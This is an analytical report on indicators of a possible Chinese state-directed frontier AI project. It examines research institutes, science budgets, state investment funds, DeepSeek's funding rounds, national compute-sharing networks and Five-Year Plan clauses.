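The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence sounds more like a national AGI project than any other body in China. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the city's Party committee and government founded the institute in 2020 with support from the science and education ministries and in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. CSET found that it had recruited about 30 top scientists from leading American and British universities. Its head, Zhu Songchun, told senior state bodies that AGI was as important as the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and satellites.

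But the institute chose not to pursue very large language models. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big task", and according to CSET his researchers draw on brain cognition and neuroscience to look for a method that learns from far fewer examples. The institute would have to abandon this approach to host a frontier project of the usual kind. Buying tens of thousands of chips would be a much stronger signal of mobilization than more speeches about AGI.

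If Zhu is right, an AGI project could be small and cheap, and most evidence about chips and data centres would not reveal it. So far, though, the most capable models everywhere have come from large training runs.

Another Beijing body, the AI for Science Institute (北京科学智能研究院), may soon have access to far more chips. In July the computer maker Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes it as China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI cards, the boards that carry the chips. Li Bin of Sugon told the China Securities Journal (2026) that the company and the institute had agreed to develop a second system of the same size.

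Li also said that no large model had yet run on 100,000 cards. Leading Chinese companies had completed training runs on about 10,000, and because of engineering problems, a model given ten times as many would hardly improve. The company teams that train large models are most likely to solve these problems, so a project that had the machine but not those teams would make little progress.

### Whether any of them could host a frontier project

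None of these bodies looks able to build a frontier model alone today. The Shanghai laboratory has capable engineers but relies on Alibaba for its starting models. Peng Cheng's existing machine is now small, and progress on its larger one is uncertain. The Beijing Institute is working on something other than frontier models.

Lack of experience is probably a bigger obstacle than staff numbers. About 125 people are listed as contributors to Intern-S2, and DeepSeek built its V3 model in 2024 with a technical team of similar size. But training a very large model from scratch is a different job from improving an existing one, and most people in China who have recently done such training work at companies.

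Money is a bigger problem. LabIndex puts Peng Cheng's budget at 10 to 12 billion yuan a year, which may be too high. Tencent alone made capital investments of 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to a June interview in the China Securities Journal (2026). Yet Tencent had missed its 2025 investment target because it could not buy enough chips. A laboratory could not outbid Tencent for chips, but it would not need to if officials decided who received them.

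A laboratory is therefore more plausible as a place for companies to work together than as a developer in its own right. It could provide a legal home, secure buildings and a director whom the central government trusts, while companies supplied the researchers, the chips and perhaps the starting model. Peng Cheng did some of this in 2021 with willing companies, but a state-directed project would have to do it with companies that did not want to take part.

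### Laboratories in the lead, companies at the centre

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives laboratories and companies roles that seem to conflict. Chapter 9, in EUCLERA's translation, supports national laboratories in "spearheading" major national science and technology tasks and in trying new ways to organise research. Chapter 10 gives companies the principal role in deciding on, funding and organising innovation, and calls for concentrating projects, platforms, data and talent in them. Officials could therefore cite the plan to support either Peng Cheng or Alibaba as the leader of a frontier project.

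Chapters 9 and 10 conflict less than they seem to. Chapter 9 includes leading technology companies in the "national strategic science and technology forces", alongside national laboratories, research institutes and universities, so a laboratory could lead a task while companies did most of the work. Laboratories are also the natural leaders in fields with almost no market yet, such as nuclear fusion. Chapter 10 fits AI better because a dozen AI developers already have customers.

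The clauses on personnel also encourage people to move toward companies. They call for making it easier for researchers to take leave to start businesses or to hold a second job, and for officials to give outstanding talent incentives to join companies. A project based in a laboratory would need people to move from companies into the laboratory.

The Plan does not assign its largest computers to laboratories either. Its list of major scientific facilities includes a neutron source, a timing system and a pulsed magnet, but no AI computer. The Plan covers the study of very large AI clusters in Chapter 12, which calls for market-oriented construction and operation of computing infrastructure.

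The EUCLERA translation uses "task-oriented" for both the national laboratory system and the new way of organising algorithm research. The shared wording may come from the translator, but a ministry could still use the two clauses together to put a national laboratory in charge of model development. The Plan does not assign any task to a named laboratory, so a later document that did so for AI would go beyond it.

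### Laboratory changes that would mark a shift

Each of these changes would be more likely if a project existed, but each could also have an ordinary cause.

| Change | Innocent explanation | What would make it less convincing |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories merge | The Plan already calls for restructuring national research institutions, and a merger can save money | The merger joins a model team in one city to a large computer in another |
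| Company researchers move to a laboratory | Joint posts are common, and the Plan encourages them | Several rivals lose the people who run their largest training runs within a few months |
| Company chips go to a laboratory | The laboratory is renting spare capacity | The company turns away customers or delays its own model |
| A laboratory receives a mandate to train a frontier model | Directors announce ambitious goals to attract funds | The mandate has a date, a required capability and an allocation of chips |
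| Papers or open models stop | A training run failed, or a new export rule covers every developer | One laboratory goes quiet while others publish, and it keeps hiring |

A merger between laboratories in different cities would be stronger evidence of mobilization than a merger within one city. Shanghai and Shenzhen both treat their laboratories as showpieces, and neither would willingly let the other take control, so a central body would probably have to force the merger. Two Beijing institutes with the same patrons could merge for purely administrative reasons.

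Transfers of staff and chips would indicate mobilization most strongly if they reached the same laboratory at about the same time. Either alone could be a normal business arrangement, but a company that gave up both would weaken its own next model.

A pause in releases or papers is the easiest change to misread. Shanghai AI Laboratory released flagship models in July 2025, February 2026 and August 2026, so the next might be due around February 2027. A delay of a few months would mean little, since Zhipu has missed a planned release too. Author lists are a better test. If dozens of the 125 contributors to Intern-S2 stopped publishing anywhere but stayed at the laboratory, they would probably be working on something secret, though it could be a military application of an existing model.

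Another change to watch for is a laboratory training a model from scratch instead of building on a company's model. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory did this for its next flagship, using tens of trillions of tokens, it would need far more computing power than it used for Intern-S1-Pro, and someone would have had to provide it. This could also happen without any mobilization, since Alibaba might stop giving away its best models and leave the laboratory no choice.

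## Budgets, state funds and state shareholdings

A national frontier model would require funding for a very large computer. China publishes a lot about its public spending, but mostly as totals that could hide a single project. The state also spends through investment funds, bonds and state-owned companies, each of which leaves a different kind of evidence.

### The central science budget

The Ministry of Finance presents its budget to the legislature every March. Its *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts central spending on science and technology at 426.4 billion yuan (about $62 billion) for 2026, up 10 percent. The ministry had also planned a 10 percent increase for 2025, to about 398 billion yuan, but central bodies spent only 387.7 billion, 7.1 percent more than in 2024.

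Science has long taken a growing share of central spending. *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (Wang, 2026) reports that the share was 8 percent in 2008 and is about 9.4 percent now. This looks like a steady priority, without the sudden jump that a crash programme might cause.

In the science passage of the budget report, the ministry promises to speed up the national major projects and to use the "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide", its English term for the new whole-of-nation system. It gives no amount for either promise or for any single project. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted the same limitation in the 2025 budget, which broke down only a few central categories.

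*China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (Chen, 2026) gives a more detailed budget, with figures for basic and applied research. Subtracting these from the total leaves a large remainder. The 2025 figures for both kinds of research can be calculated from the growth rates.

| Billion yuan | Spent in 2025 | Budget for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 100.5 | 116.9 | +16.3% |
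| Applied research | 181.0 | 156.9 | −13.3% |
| Everything else | 106.2 | 152.6 | +44% |
| Total | 387.7 | 426.4 | +10% |

The remainder grew by about 46 billion yuan, more than the whole science budget did. This "everything else" includes China's budget headings for technology development, research facilities, popular science and the national major projects, and is not a secret fund. Its growth may also be a matter of timing. The ministry told Chen that applied research fell because 2025 was the last year of the old five-year plan and some projects for the new one were not yet final. The ministry may be holding money for those projects under another heading.

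Still, 46 billion yuan would buy a very large computer, and neither Chen nor Wang explains the increase. The ministry should publish the final accounts for 2026 in mid-2027, and they may show where the money went.

### What ministries and agencies publish

The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research through tens of thousands of grants a year, is among the more open central agencies. CGTN (2026) reports that the foundation has 41.86 billion yuan for its science fund in 2026, or 81.71 percent of its budget, which implies a total budget of about 51 billion yuan. The foundation's 2026 budget document contains nine tables, including one for official cars, receptions and foreign travel. The tables, however, sort money by accounting category, so they show how much goes to research grants but not what research the grants fund.

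Local science departments publish similar tables but sometimes withhold descriptions of their functions. Shanghai's science commission (2026) replaces the description with the single character 略, "omitted". Guizhou's science and technology department (2026) states that under the relevant rules its main functions are not public. One possible reason is that these departments now also serve the provincial Party science commissions set up after 2023. An outsider could therefore see such a department's spending double but not find out why.

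China's Budget Law exempts state secrets from publication, so a classified project would not appear under its own name in any of these accounts. Its cost might still be included in the totals, so an unexplained change in a total can be more informative than the accompanying descriptions.

### Money outside the science budget

Local governments spend about twice as much on science as the central government. Finance Minister Lan Fo'an said China had allocated nearly 1.3 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2026, according to CGTN's *Finance minister* (2026). Subtracting the central government's share leaves about 870 billion yuan for the provinces and the cities and counties below them. This local money pays for laboratories, company subsidies and vouchers for computing power. MERICS (2026) points out that the finance ministry publishes no national spending targets by category, so nobody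 outside government can compare the local total with a detailed plan.

Monthly figures are too erratic to fill the gap. MERICS found that national science spending rose 8 percent in January and February 2026 compared with a year earlier. *前四个月我国科学技术支出2901亿元* (刘, 2026) reports that spending for the first four months was 290.1 billion yuan, down 1.8 percent. Anyone who took the February figure as the start of a mobilization would have had to withdraw the claim two months later.

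A large project would be easier to hide in spending funded by special treasury bonds. The central government is issuing 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long bonds in 2026, including 800 billion for "major national strategies and security capacity-building in key areas". A national AI computer would easily fit this description. In 2025 the same amount supported more than 1,400 projects, an average of about 570 million yuan each, and the budget report does not list them. The bonds are also in a separate budget for government funds, so the 426.4 billion yuan for science does not include them.

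Local governments can issue up to 4.4 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds in 2026. The 2025 quota was the same size and supported over 48,000 projects. A city could use these bonds to build a data centre, but it would be building it for its own economy unless a central body told it whom the data centre had to serve.

State-owned companies can provide money faster than either kind of bond. The central government budgeted for 225 billion yuan from their profits in 2025 but collected 390 billion, after the State Council approved a higher collection rate during the year. Beijing used the money mainly to support the general budget, but the increase shows that it can raise an extra 165 billion yuan without waiting for the next annual plan.

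State-owned companies' investments are harder to track because they never pass through the state budget. If China Telecom buys AI servers, as the state-assets regulator wants, it pays from its own funds, and its accounts will normally show the purchase only as part of a larger sum for capital spending.

In a guidance fund, the state puts in some of the capital, invites banks and companies to add more, and hires managers to choose the investments. In 2025 the planning commission announced a national venture capital guidance fund that was to attract about $138 billion, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. Three regional funds under it, each worth more than 50 billion yuan, had completed registration by the end of that year, as China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) reports.

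These funds usually spread their money widely. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, found that government venture funds had invested $912 billion in a decade and that 23 percent of it went to 1.4 million AI-related firms. That averages about $150,000 per firm. A state that wanted one frontier model would have to concentrate its venture capital on far fewer firms.

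### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

China's best-known state fund for AI has 60.06 billion yuan in capital, or about $8 billion. Some English-language pages say 600 billion yuan, probably from misreading the Chinese unit 亿, which means 100 million, as "billion". Huanqiu gives the fund's capital as 600.6亿元. The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm* has the correct figure, from company registration data.

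China's industry and finance ministries guided the creation of an AI fund in January 2025, according to *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025). Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company in Shanghai, manages the fund. The money comes from the third phase of the national chip investment fund, which zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, describes as the AI fund's sole limited partner, an investor that supplies capital but does not run the fund.

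That third phase has 344 billion yuan from 19 state shareholders, including six large state-owned banks, and Fortune (2024) reports that the finance ministry holds the largest stake. The AI fund's 60 billion yuan is about 17 percent of that capital rather than new public money, so adding the two funds together counts the 60 billion twice.

The fund's mandate covers the whole AI supply chain, from computing power and algorithms to data and applications. Zhang Jianhua, the industry ministry official who oversees the fund, singled out embodied AI and promised support for companies in Shenzhen. The investment database Fundable lists only one holding for the fund, the robot maker Deep Robotics, but this list is incomplete because it omits the fund's far more important stake in DeepSeek.

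### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In April there was talk of a round of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. By June the company had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed 20 billion yuan of his own money. Tencent was considering investing 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

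According to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, not into DeepSeek itself. They got no voting rights and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek, got voting rights and can sell at any time.

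This account depends heavily on The Information, which broke the story and attributed it to two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and other reports on the deal's structure mostly repeat the same details.

None of these reports gives the size of the state's stake, but it can't be very large. *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* puts the company's valuation above 330 billion yuan. If Liang paid 20 billion of a 50-billion round, the other investors together got about 9 percent of the company. If Tencent and CATL also invested the sums they were discussing, at most 15 billion was left for the state fund and any other investors, which would buy less than 5 percent. These figures are rough because the round was somewhat larger than 50 billion yuan.

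The structure seems meant mainly to protect Liang from commercial investors. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI. He had also said he put basic research ahead of short-term profit. A shareholder like Tencent might otherwise have used its votes to push for more products. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, likewise emphasises that the company withheld control from its investors.

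The reason the state fund got better terms is less clear. Liang may have been unable to refuse, or may have welcomed an official shareholder as political protection. The fund's managers, who have to answer for public money, may also have needed a direct holding that they could value and sell. The stake would be a sign of state power over DeepSeek if Liang could not refuse, but not if the terms only met the fund's accounting needs.

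A larger round followed in October. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, collected early reports of at least $12 billion, with Tencent among the backers. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* later reported a total of nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

Company records have since shown that the partnership DeepSeek set up for the round includes Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, China Telecom, the social media company Xiaohongshu and several private investment firms, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile and China Telecom belong to the central state, but neither has a vote if this partnership works like the one in June.

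China Telecom also trains its own language model, so its stake in DeepSeek is a stake in a competitor, which companies often buy as a hedge. If this were a state-directed project, one would expect China Telecom to stop its own training and give the chips to DeepSeek. Nothing in the registration records suggests that it has done so.

The two rounds total about 160 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the state AI fund's capital. DeepSeek can evidently raise money without becoming a state project. But it is short of chips, and the state could help with that shortage in ways that Tencent's money cannot.

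### What a minority stake lets the state direct

Under China's Company Law, any shareholder in a limited liability company can read its financial reports and the minutes of shareholder meetings. Holders of a tenth of the votes can call a special meeting. Holders of more than a third can block the biggest decisions, such as a merger, a change in capital or a new company charter, because these need two-thirds of the votes. Ordinary decisions normally need a majority.

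With a stake of less than 10 percent, the AI fund could learn a good deal about DeepSeek's finances but could not call a special shareholders' meeting by itself. It also could not order the company to train a particular model, lend its engineers to a laboratory or give up its chips.

A private agreement could give the AI fund more power at DeepSeek than its votes do, though no such agreement has become public. In 2021 a state-owned investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. A similar seat at DeepSeek, or a veto over certain decisions, would make the fund's small stake a poor measure of its influence.

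The stake also matters less than it seems because the state has other ways to influence DeepSeek. Regulators license its chatbot, and officials can affect its access to chips and government customers, as they could before the fund invested. DeepSeek was also already coordinating with domestic suppliers, which Angela Huyue Zhang expects the investment to promote. It released its V4 model, which runs on Huawei chips, two months before the June round closed.

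The Chinese government can exert strong control over who owns Chinese AI technology without holding a stake itself. It ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus then raised more than $500 million as an independent company, reopened its Beijing office and began hiring heavily, according to Peng. Despite the state's control over the sale, nobody pooled Manus's engineers with those of another developer, and the company is now competing for staff again.

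### What a frontier cluster would cost

Prices for large clusters of Chinese chips are hard to establish, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Take a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI cards, the size of Sugon's Dawning 8000. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, an American cluster with 200,000 chips, had cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Chinese cards are weaker and probably cheaper, but the project would also need buildings and a power supply. At 300,000 yuan ($44,000) per card for everything, the cluster would cost

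100,000 × 300,000 yuan = 30 billion yuan.

This would be one of the largest training clusters in China but much smaller than the biggest American ones. Leading US companies now build data centres that draw a gigawatt or more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The lower figure is about 340 billion yuan.

For comparison, Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years is roughly 120 billion yuan a year. Tencent was spending at a similar rate in early 2026. The table shows each cluster's full cost as a share of one year's money in each channel, except for the AI fund, where it is a share of the capital for the fund's whole life.

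| Source of money | Billion yuan | 100,000-card cluster | One-gigawatt cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central science budget, 2026 | 426.4 | 7% | 80% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60.1 | 50% | 5.7 times |
| Alibaba's average yearly investment | 120 | 25% | 2.8 times |
| Treasury bonds for national strategies, 2026 | 800 | 4% | 43% |
| Defence spending, 2025 | 1,785 | 2% | 19% |

The AI fund is the least likely place to hide even the smaller cluster. The cluster would take half the fund's capital, leaving little for the rest of the supply chain, and the fund's purchases of company shares usually appear in public registration records. The central science budget could hide it more easily. Adding 30 billion yuan to that budget would have raised this year's growth from 10 percent to about 18 percent, which people would have noticed, but the same sum could fit within the unexplained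 increase of 46 billion yuan without changing the total.

Spending of 30 billion yuan would be easier to hide in the defence budget, because the budget report gives only a single figure for defence and the sum is about a quarter of the planned increase for 2026. Hiding it in the bonds for national strategies would also work, although a project 50 times the average size would attract attention within the planning commission and from provinces that wanted the money.

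State-owned companies are probably the best channel for buying a cluster of this size without drawing attention. China Mobile and China Telecom already buy AI servers for their cloud businesses, so an unusually large order would look like ordinary expansion, at least until customers found that they could not rent the machines. The companies could also spread the purchase over two years and several subsidiaries. The purchase would not appear in the budget, and the first evidence would come from suppliers, construction or electricity use.

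None of these channels could easily fund a gigawatt cluster in one year. Spread over three years, the cost would be about 113 billion yuan a year, or 14 percent of the bonds for national strategies. The government could cover that without raising the published total, but hundreds of smaller projects would lose their funding, and local officials would ask for an explanation.

A state-directed project could also avoid most of this spending. If Beijing ordered companies to lend chips they already owned, it might pay only for salaries, electricity and some new network equipment. The lack of a large new item in the budget is therefore weak evidence against a project, though it does make it less likely that the state is building a new cluster the size of American ones at public expense.

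### Budgetary changes that would mark a shift

A separate line in the central budget for one AI programme would be the easiest change to interpret. It would reserve money for that programme, which is one of the tests of a state-directed project, and require the finance ministry to report the programme's spending every year. A line for "artificial intelligence" in general would mean much less, because ministries could divide the money among hundreds of recipients. A secret programme would not have either kind of budget line.

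A bond issue for AI computing would be more ambiguous because the government already treats data centres as infrastructure. It might borrow to build them, as it does for railways, and sell the capacity to any customer. The bond would point to a frontier project if the money went to a single site and the documents named one user. Funding construction would also go beyond the Five-Year Plan's call to study very large clusters.

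The unexplained part of the science budget has already grown by 44 percent, so it is the first change to check when the next budget report comes out, which is due in March 2027. If applied research funding recovers and the unexplained part shrinks, officials were probably waiting to assign money to projects under the new plan. If the unexplained part grows again by tens of billions of yuan and the detailed tables do not account for it, a large undisclosed programme would become more likely. AI would be only one possible purpose, alongside chips, space and nuclear fusion.

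Grants could also move from many recipients to one. The finance ministry wants to combine competitive funding with stable support, and it attributes part of this year's rise in basic research spending to more money for laboratories, so some concentration is already under way for ordinary reasons. A stronger sign of mobilization would be a funding round for large models that went from dozens of winners one year to a single winner the next, with the same total. Losing applicants would know about the change even if the ministry did not announce it, and universities that had relied on the grants might mention it in their accounts.

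State shareholdings would matter most if they gave the state control. A third of the votes at DeepSeek would let the state block major decisions, and half would let it make ordinary ones. Control could also change without anyone selling shares. Outside investors' money is held in partnerships, and Liang, as manager of the June partnership, presumably casts the votes that go with its shares. If a state-owned firm replaced him as manager, the state could gain a large block of votes at once. Company records could show such a change.

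If the same state body gained control of two or three leading developers within a few months, that would be much stronger evidence of mobilization than control of DeepSeek alone. The evidence would be stronger still if that body then cancelled one company's next model and moved the computing time to another company.

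## Rules for sharing and allocating computing power

Beijing could get the chips for a national frontier model by making companies lend the ones they already own. That would take rules about who must lend what, and to whom. China has many rules about sharing compute. In practice, data-centre owners list capacity on a common platform and customers rent it. State media call this pooling the nation's computing power, but a state-directed project would need stricter pooling, in which one allocator decides who uses several owners' chips.

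### Who connects to the networks

The government launched East Data, West Computing (东数西算) in 2022 to steer data centres towards western regions with cheap renewable power, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that signals from there reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds. The programme has eight hubs and ten "clusters", a term it uses for districts full of data centres. A training cluster is a set of chips wired together to work as one machine, so a headline about a new national cluster may have nothing to do with training.

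The nationwide integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网) is meant to join these hubs to data centres elsewhere through fast links and common standards. In April 2026 a top-level decision placed it among "six networks" of basic infrastructure, beside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. People's Daily (2026) reports that a test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory already monitors much of the capacity the network would connect, with 1.37 million petaflops of AI computing capacity in view, about 72 percent of the national total.

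Two agencies are building parts of this system. The National Data Administration is responsible for the monitoring and scheduling platform. The industry ministry oversees "interconnection nodes", which give computing resources a standard identifier and let customers find and rent them. The ministry had approved 17 regional nodes by September, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If one agency took over both systems and could also give orders to data-centre owners, China would have the allocator it now lacks.

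The National Supercomputing Network mainly serves science and industry. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* reports that it links more than 30 computing centres to users from over a thousand agencies, companies, universities and institutes. In December 2025 its operators added an AI agent that takes a request in ordinary language, splits it into tasks and allocates computing power to each. The agent serves only users who request a service and draws only on centres that have joined the network.

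### How a job finds a machine, and who pays

People's Daily explains that a computing network sends the customer's data and tasks to a distant data centre, which does the work and returns the result. The computing power stays at the data centre, unlike electricity, which flows through a power grid. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, says planners choose the data centre according to the task's urgency, its budget and the type of chip it needs.

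Another expert compares the network to a motorway where remote surgery gets the emergency lane, while model training and film rendering can queue for machines with slower connections. This ranking makes sense because training can tolerate delays that surgery cannot, but a frontier project would need training to come first.

Customers normally pay for computing power by the "card-hour", the use of one chip for an hour, and some cities lower the price with vouchers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers (Lian, 2026), about one six-hundredth of the estimated 30 billion yuan cost of a 100,000-card cluster. Vouchers help small companies try out models, and customers choose which suppliers receive the money.

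Companies can also combine rented capacity themselves. Fang Lei, an executive, told the China Securities Journal that a dedicated long-distance line now costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, while it might once have cost more than a million. He expects model developers to buy computing power from several suppliers and use it together over such lines. He thinks users should do the combining because they care most about the cost.

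Nobody has settled who would allocate computing power for the whole country. Zhang's list of unsolved problems includes setting up a single dispatcher and finding a way to share the benefits. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory describes three stages in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first, a live database of the country's computing resources, is about 70 percent complete. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks within companies or between cooperating firms. The third, moving tasks freely among all providers, could take one or two decades.

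Spare capacity may also be smaller than the national totals suggest. *织就算力一张网* (2026) cites a manager at a Sugon subsidiary who says scheduling has raised the supercomputing network's utilisation from under 50 percent to full load. The network's core node in Zhengzhou has tens of thousands of domestic accelerators. The manager works for a supplier and has reason to exaggerate, but if he is right, the network has few idle chips to lend, and a state project could get computing power from it only by displacing paying customers.

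### Why a network is not a training cluster

Scheduling works well for jobs that can run separately, but a large training run is a single job in which tens of thousands of similar chips must constantly exchange results. If a model with a trillion parameters trains on 10,000 chips split into two equal groups, each group holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups combine their corrections after every step. At 16 bits per parameter, each group has to send 16 trillion bits per step.

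Chips in recent training clusters typically have network connections of about 400 gigabits per second, so 5,000 of them can together send 2,000 trillion bits per second. One channel on a modern long-distance fibre carries about as much as one chip's connection.

| Link between the two halves | Bits per second | Time to send 16 trillion bits | Delay each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one data centre | 2,000 trillion | 0.008 seconds | About 0.01 milliseconds |
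| One long-distance channel | 0.4 trillion | 40 seconds | Up to 20 milliseconds |
| A fibre with 80 such channels | 32 trillion | 0.5 seconds | Up to 20 milliseconds |

Huanqiu puts the delay between the eight hubs at 20 milliseconds. The best-placed hub, Chengdu-Chongqing, reaches the others within 12.4 milliseconds. The remaining figures are round numbers for ideal conditions.

A wait of 40 seconds after every step would leave the chips idle much of the time. An owner with a whole fibre to itself could train across two sites, because a wait of half a second would be tolerable. The link's delay is harder to avoid, since chips that share one copy of the model also exchange results layer by layer, and each exchange must finish before the next calculation starts. With 200 exchanges in a row, a 20-millisecond link adds 4 seconds of waiting, compared with 0.002 seconds inside the building.

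Developers who train across sites therefore try to keep each copy of the model in one place. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several data centres on its own private network. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published the same year, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their work. In tests on small models, it cut communication about 500-fold. For a frontier model, each site would still need its own large cluster.

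Much of China's AI capacity is harder to combine because it comes from different chipmakers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, named mixed chips at scattered sites and slow data transmission as constraints in its 2026 report on AI computing services, *智能算力服务研究报告*. Chen (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that moving a model from one make of chip to another also takes costly engineering work.

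To remove this obstacle, the national action plan for computing interconnection, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for joint training on mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 cards, for models of up to ten trillion parameters. If this works, a central project could use more of the country's existing chips, and new rules on pooling would deserve more weight as indicators of mobilization.

Large numbers of chips can also run one model without training it. Zhipu ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 domestic chips in an unannounced trial, processing 62 trillion tokens. Answering users' requests involves many separate jobs, so the trial doesn't show that the same chips could train a model together.

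### The computing clauses of the Five-Year Plan

Chapter 12 of the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for stronger nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power to improve access and achieve "the precise matching of supply and demand" (EUCLERA translation). The same passage calls for market-oriented construction and operation, and encourages governments to buy computing services and lease capacity, which means paying for them as other customers do.

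In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads these clauses as an efficiency measure. US export controls limit how many good chips China can get, so planners want to fill underused data centres and stop local governments from building unneeded ones. Her reading fits the official position. In June a spokesperson for the planning commission said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network and that the commission would coordinate and guide, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

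Measures meant to improve efficiency could still make it easier for the government to direct computing power later. Schaefer points out that the Plan encourages organisations to move from their own small data centres to public clouds. About 28 percent of computing in China uses the cloud, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. If the policy works, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a few others will hold more of the country's AI chips, and the government would have fewer owners to deal with when allocating them.

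The action plan for interconnection, which predates the Five-Year Plan, also creates tools that an allocator could use. Each pool of chips is to carry an identifier that records its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. The plan aims to link the "public computing resources" (公共算力资源) of China's leading computing companies by 2026, and most such resources nationwide by 2028. "Public" most likely means capacity offered to outside customers. If so, the scheme would exclude the clusters on which Alibaba or ByteDance train their own models, although those chips would be the most useful to a frontier project. If a later version dropped the word 公共 ("public"), companies might have to list their private clusters too.

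### The very large cluster

The Five-Year Plan tells officials only to study the case for very large AI computing clusters (超大规模智算集群). In such a study, officials assess whether a cluster is needed, whether suppliers could deliver the chips, where the power would come from and who would use the cluster, and they can conclude that none should be built.

Under China's 2019 regulations on government investment, a state-funded project needs separate approval. The body proposing it must submit a project proposal, a feasibility report and a preliminary design. The completed documents specify the site, size, budget and organisation responsible for the work. A company using its own money usually only has to register its project with local officials, though a large data centre also needs an energy review. A company could therefore finish a very large cluster while the state was still considering whether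 to build one.

The central government published a lot about computing in 2026, but by early December it had not publicly approved any very large cluster with a named operator.

- In May the data administration released a work plan to speed up the nationwide network, according to Cheng (2026), in *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network*.
- On 2 September a deputy director of the planning commission chaired a meeting on the six networks, which the NDRC (2026), as the commission is known, says urged departments and localities to draw up lists of projects and share information with banks.
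- Later that month the industry ministry published a five-year plan for its sector, with 3.8 trillion yuan of cumulative investment in information infrastructure by 2030. The ministry aims to raise AI computing capacity to 9,800 exaflops, about 4.5 times the June figure.
- In October, central guidelines on productive forces included the network among their tasks, as Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports.

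These documents call for more capacity in many places. A hundred medium-sized data centres would meet the ministry's target just as well as one enormous cluster.

Also in June, the press report *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a bigger central plan for a $295 billion national grid of data centres that would run mostly on domestic chips. Even if the sum is right, the grid would mainly add capacity for customers to rent.

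A cluster announced as "very large" could also be smaller than the phrase suggested. In June Chongqing's government published a plan for a computing hub (2026) that supports companies in building such a cluster on market terms at a base in Xinjiang. The plan applies the Five-Year Plan's phrase, 超大规模智算集群, to a cluster of 10,000 cards, while Meituan used five times as many chips to train LongCat-2.0. Anyone who searched only for the phrase would mistake Chongqing's plan for a breakthrough.

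Beijing could create a state cluster by repurposing a project that is already planned or built. Investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 728.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026). Only 13.6 percent of the projects were operating, and 71.6 percent were still in planning or preparation. An amended approval might therefore matter more than a new one.

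### State-owned suppliers and domestic chips

Ren reports that in February the state-assets regulator asked centrally owned companies to supply AI computing infrastructure, expand investment in it, and develop it together with electricity supply. According to Wu, telecom operators, the largest of which belong to the central state, accounted for more than half of the large data-centre tenders in the first seven months of 2026. China Mobile is building data-centre parks that draw a gigawatt or more. The power company Datang has connected a 500-megawatt solar plant directly to a computing park in Ningxia.

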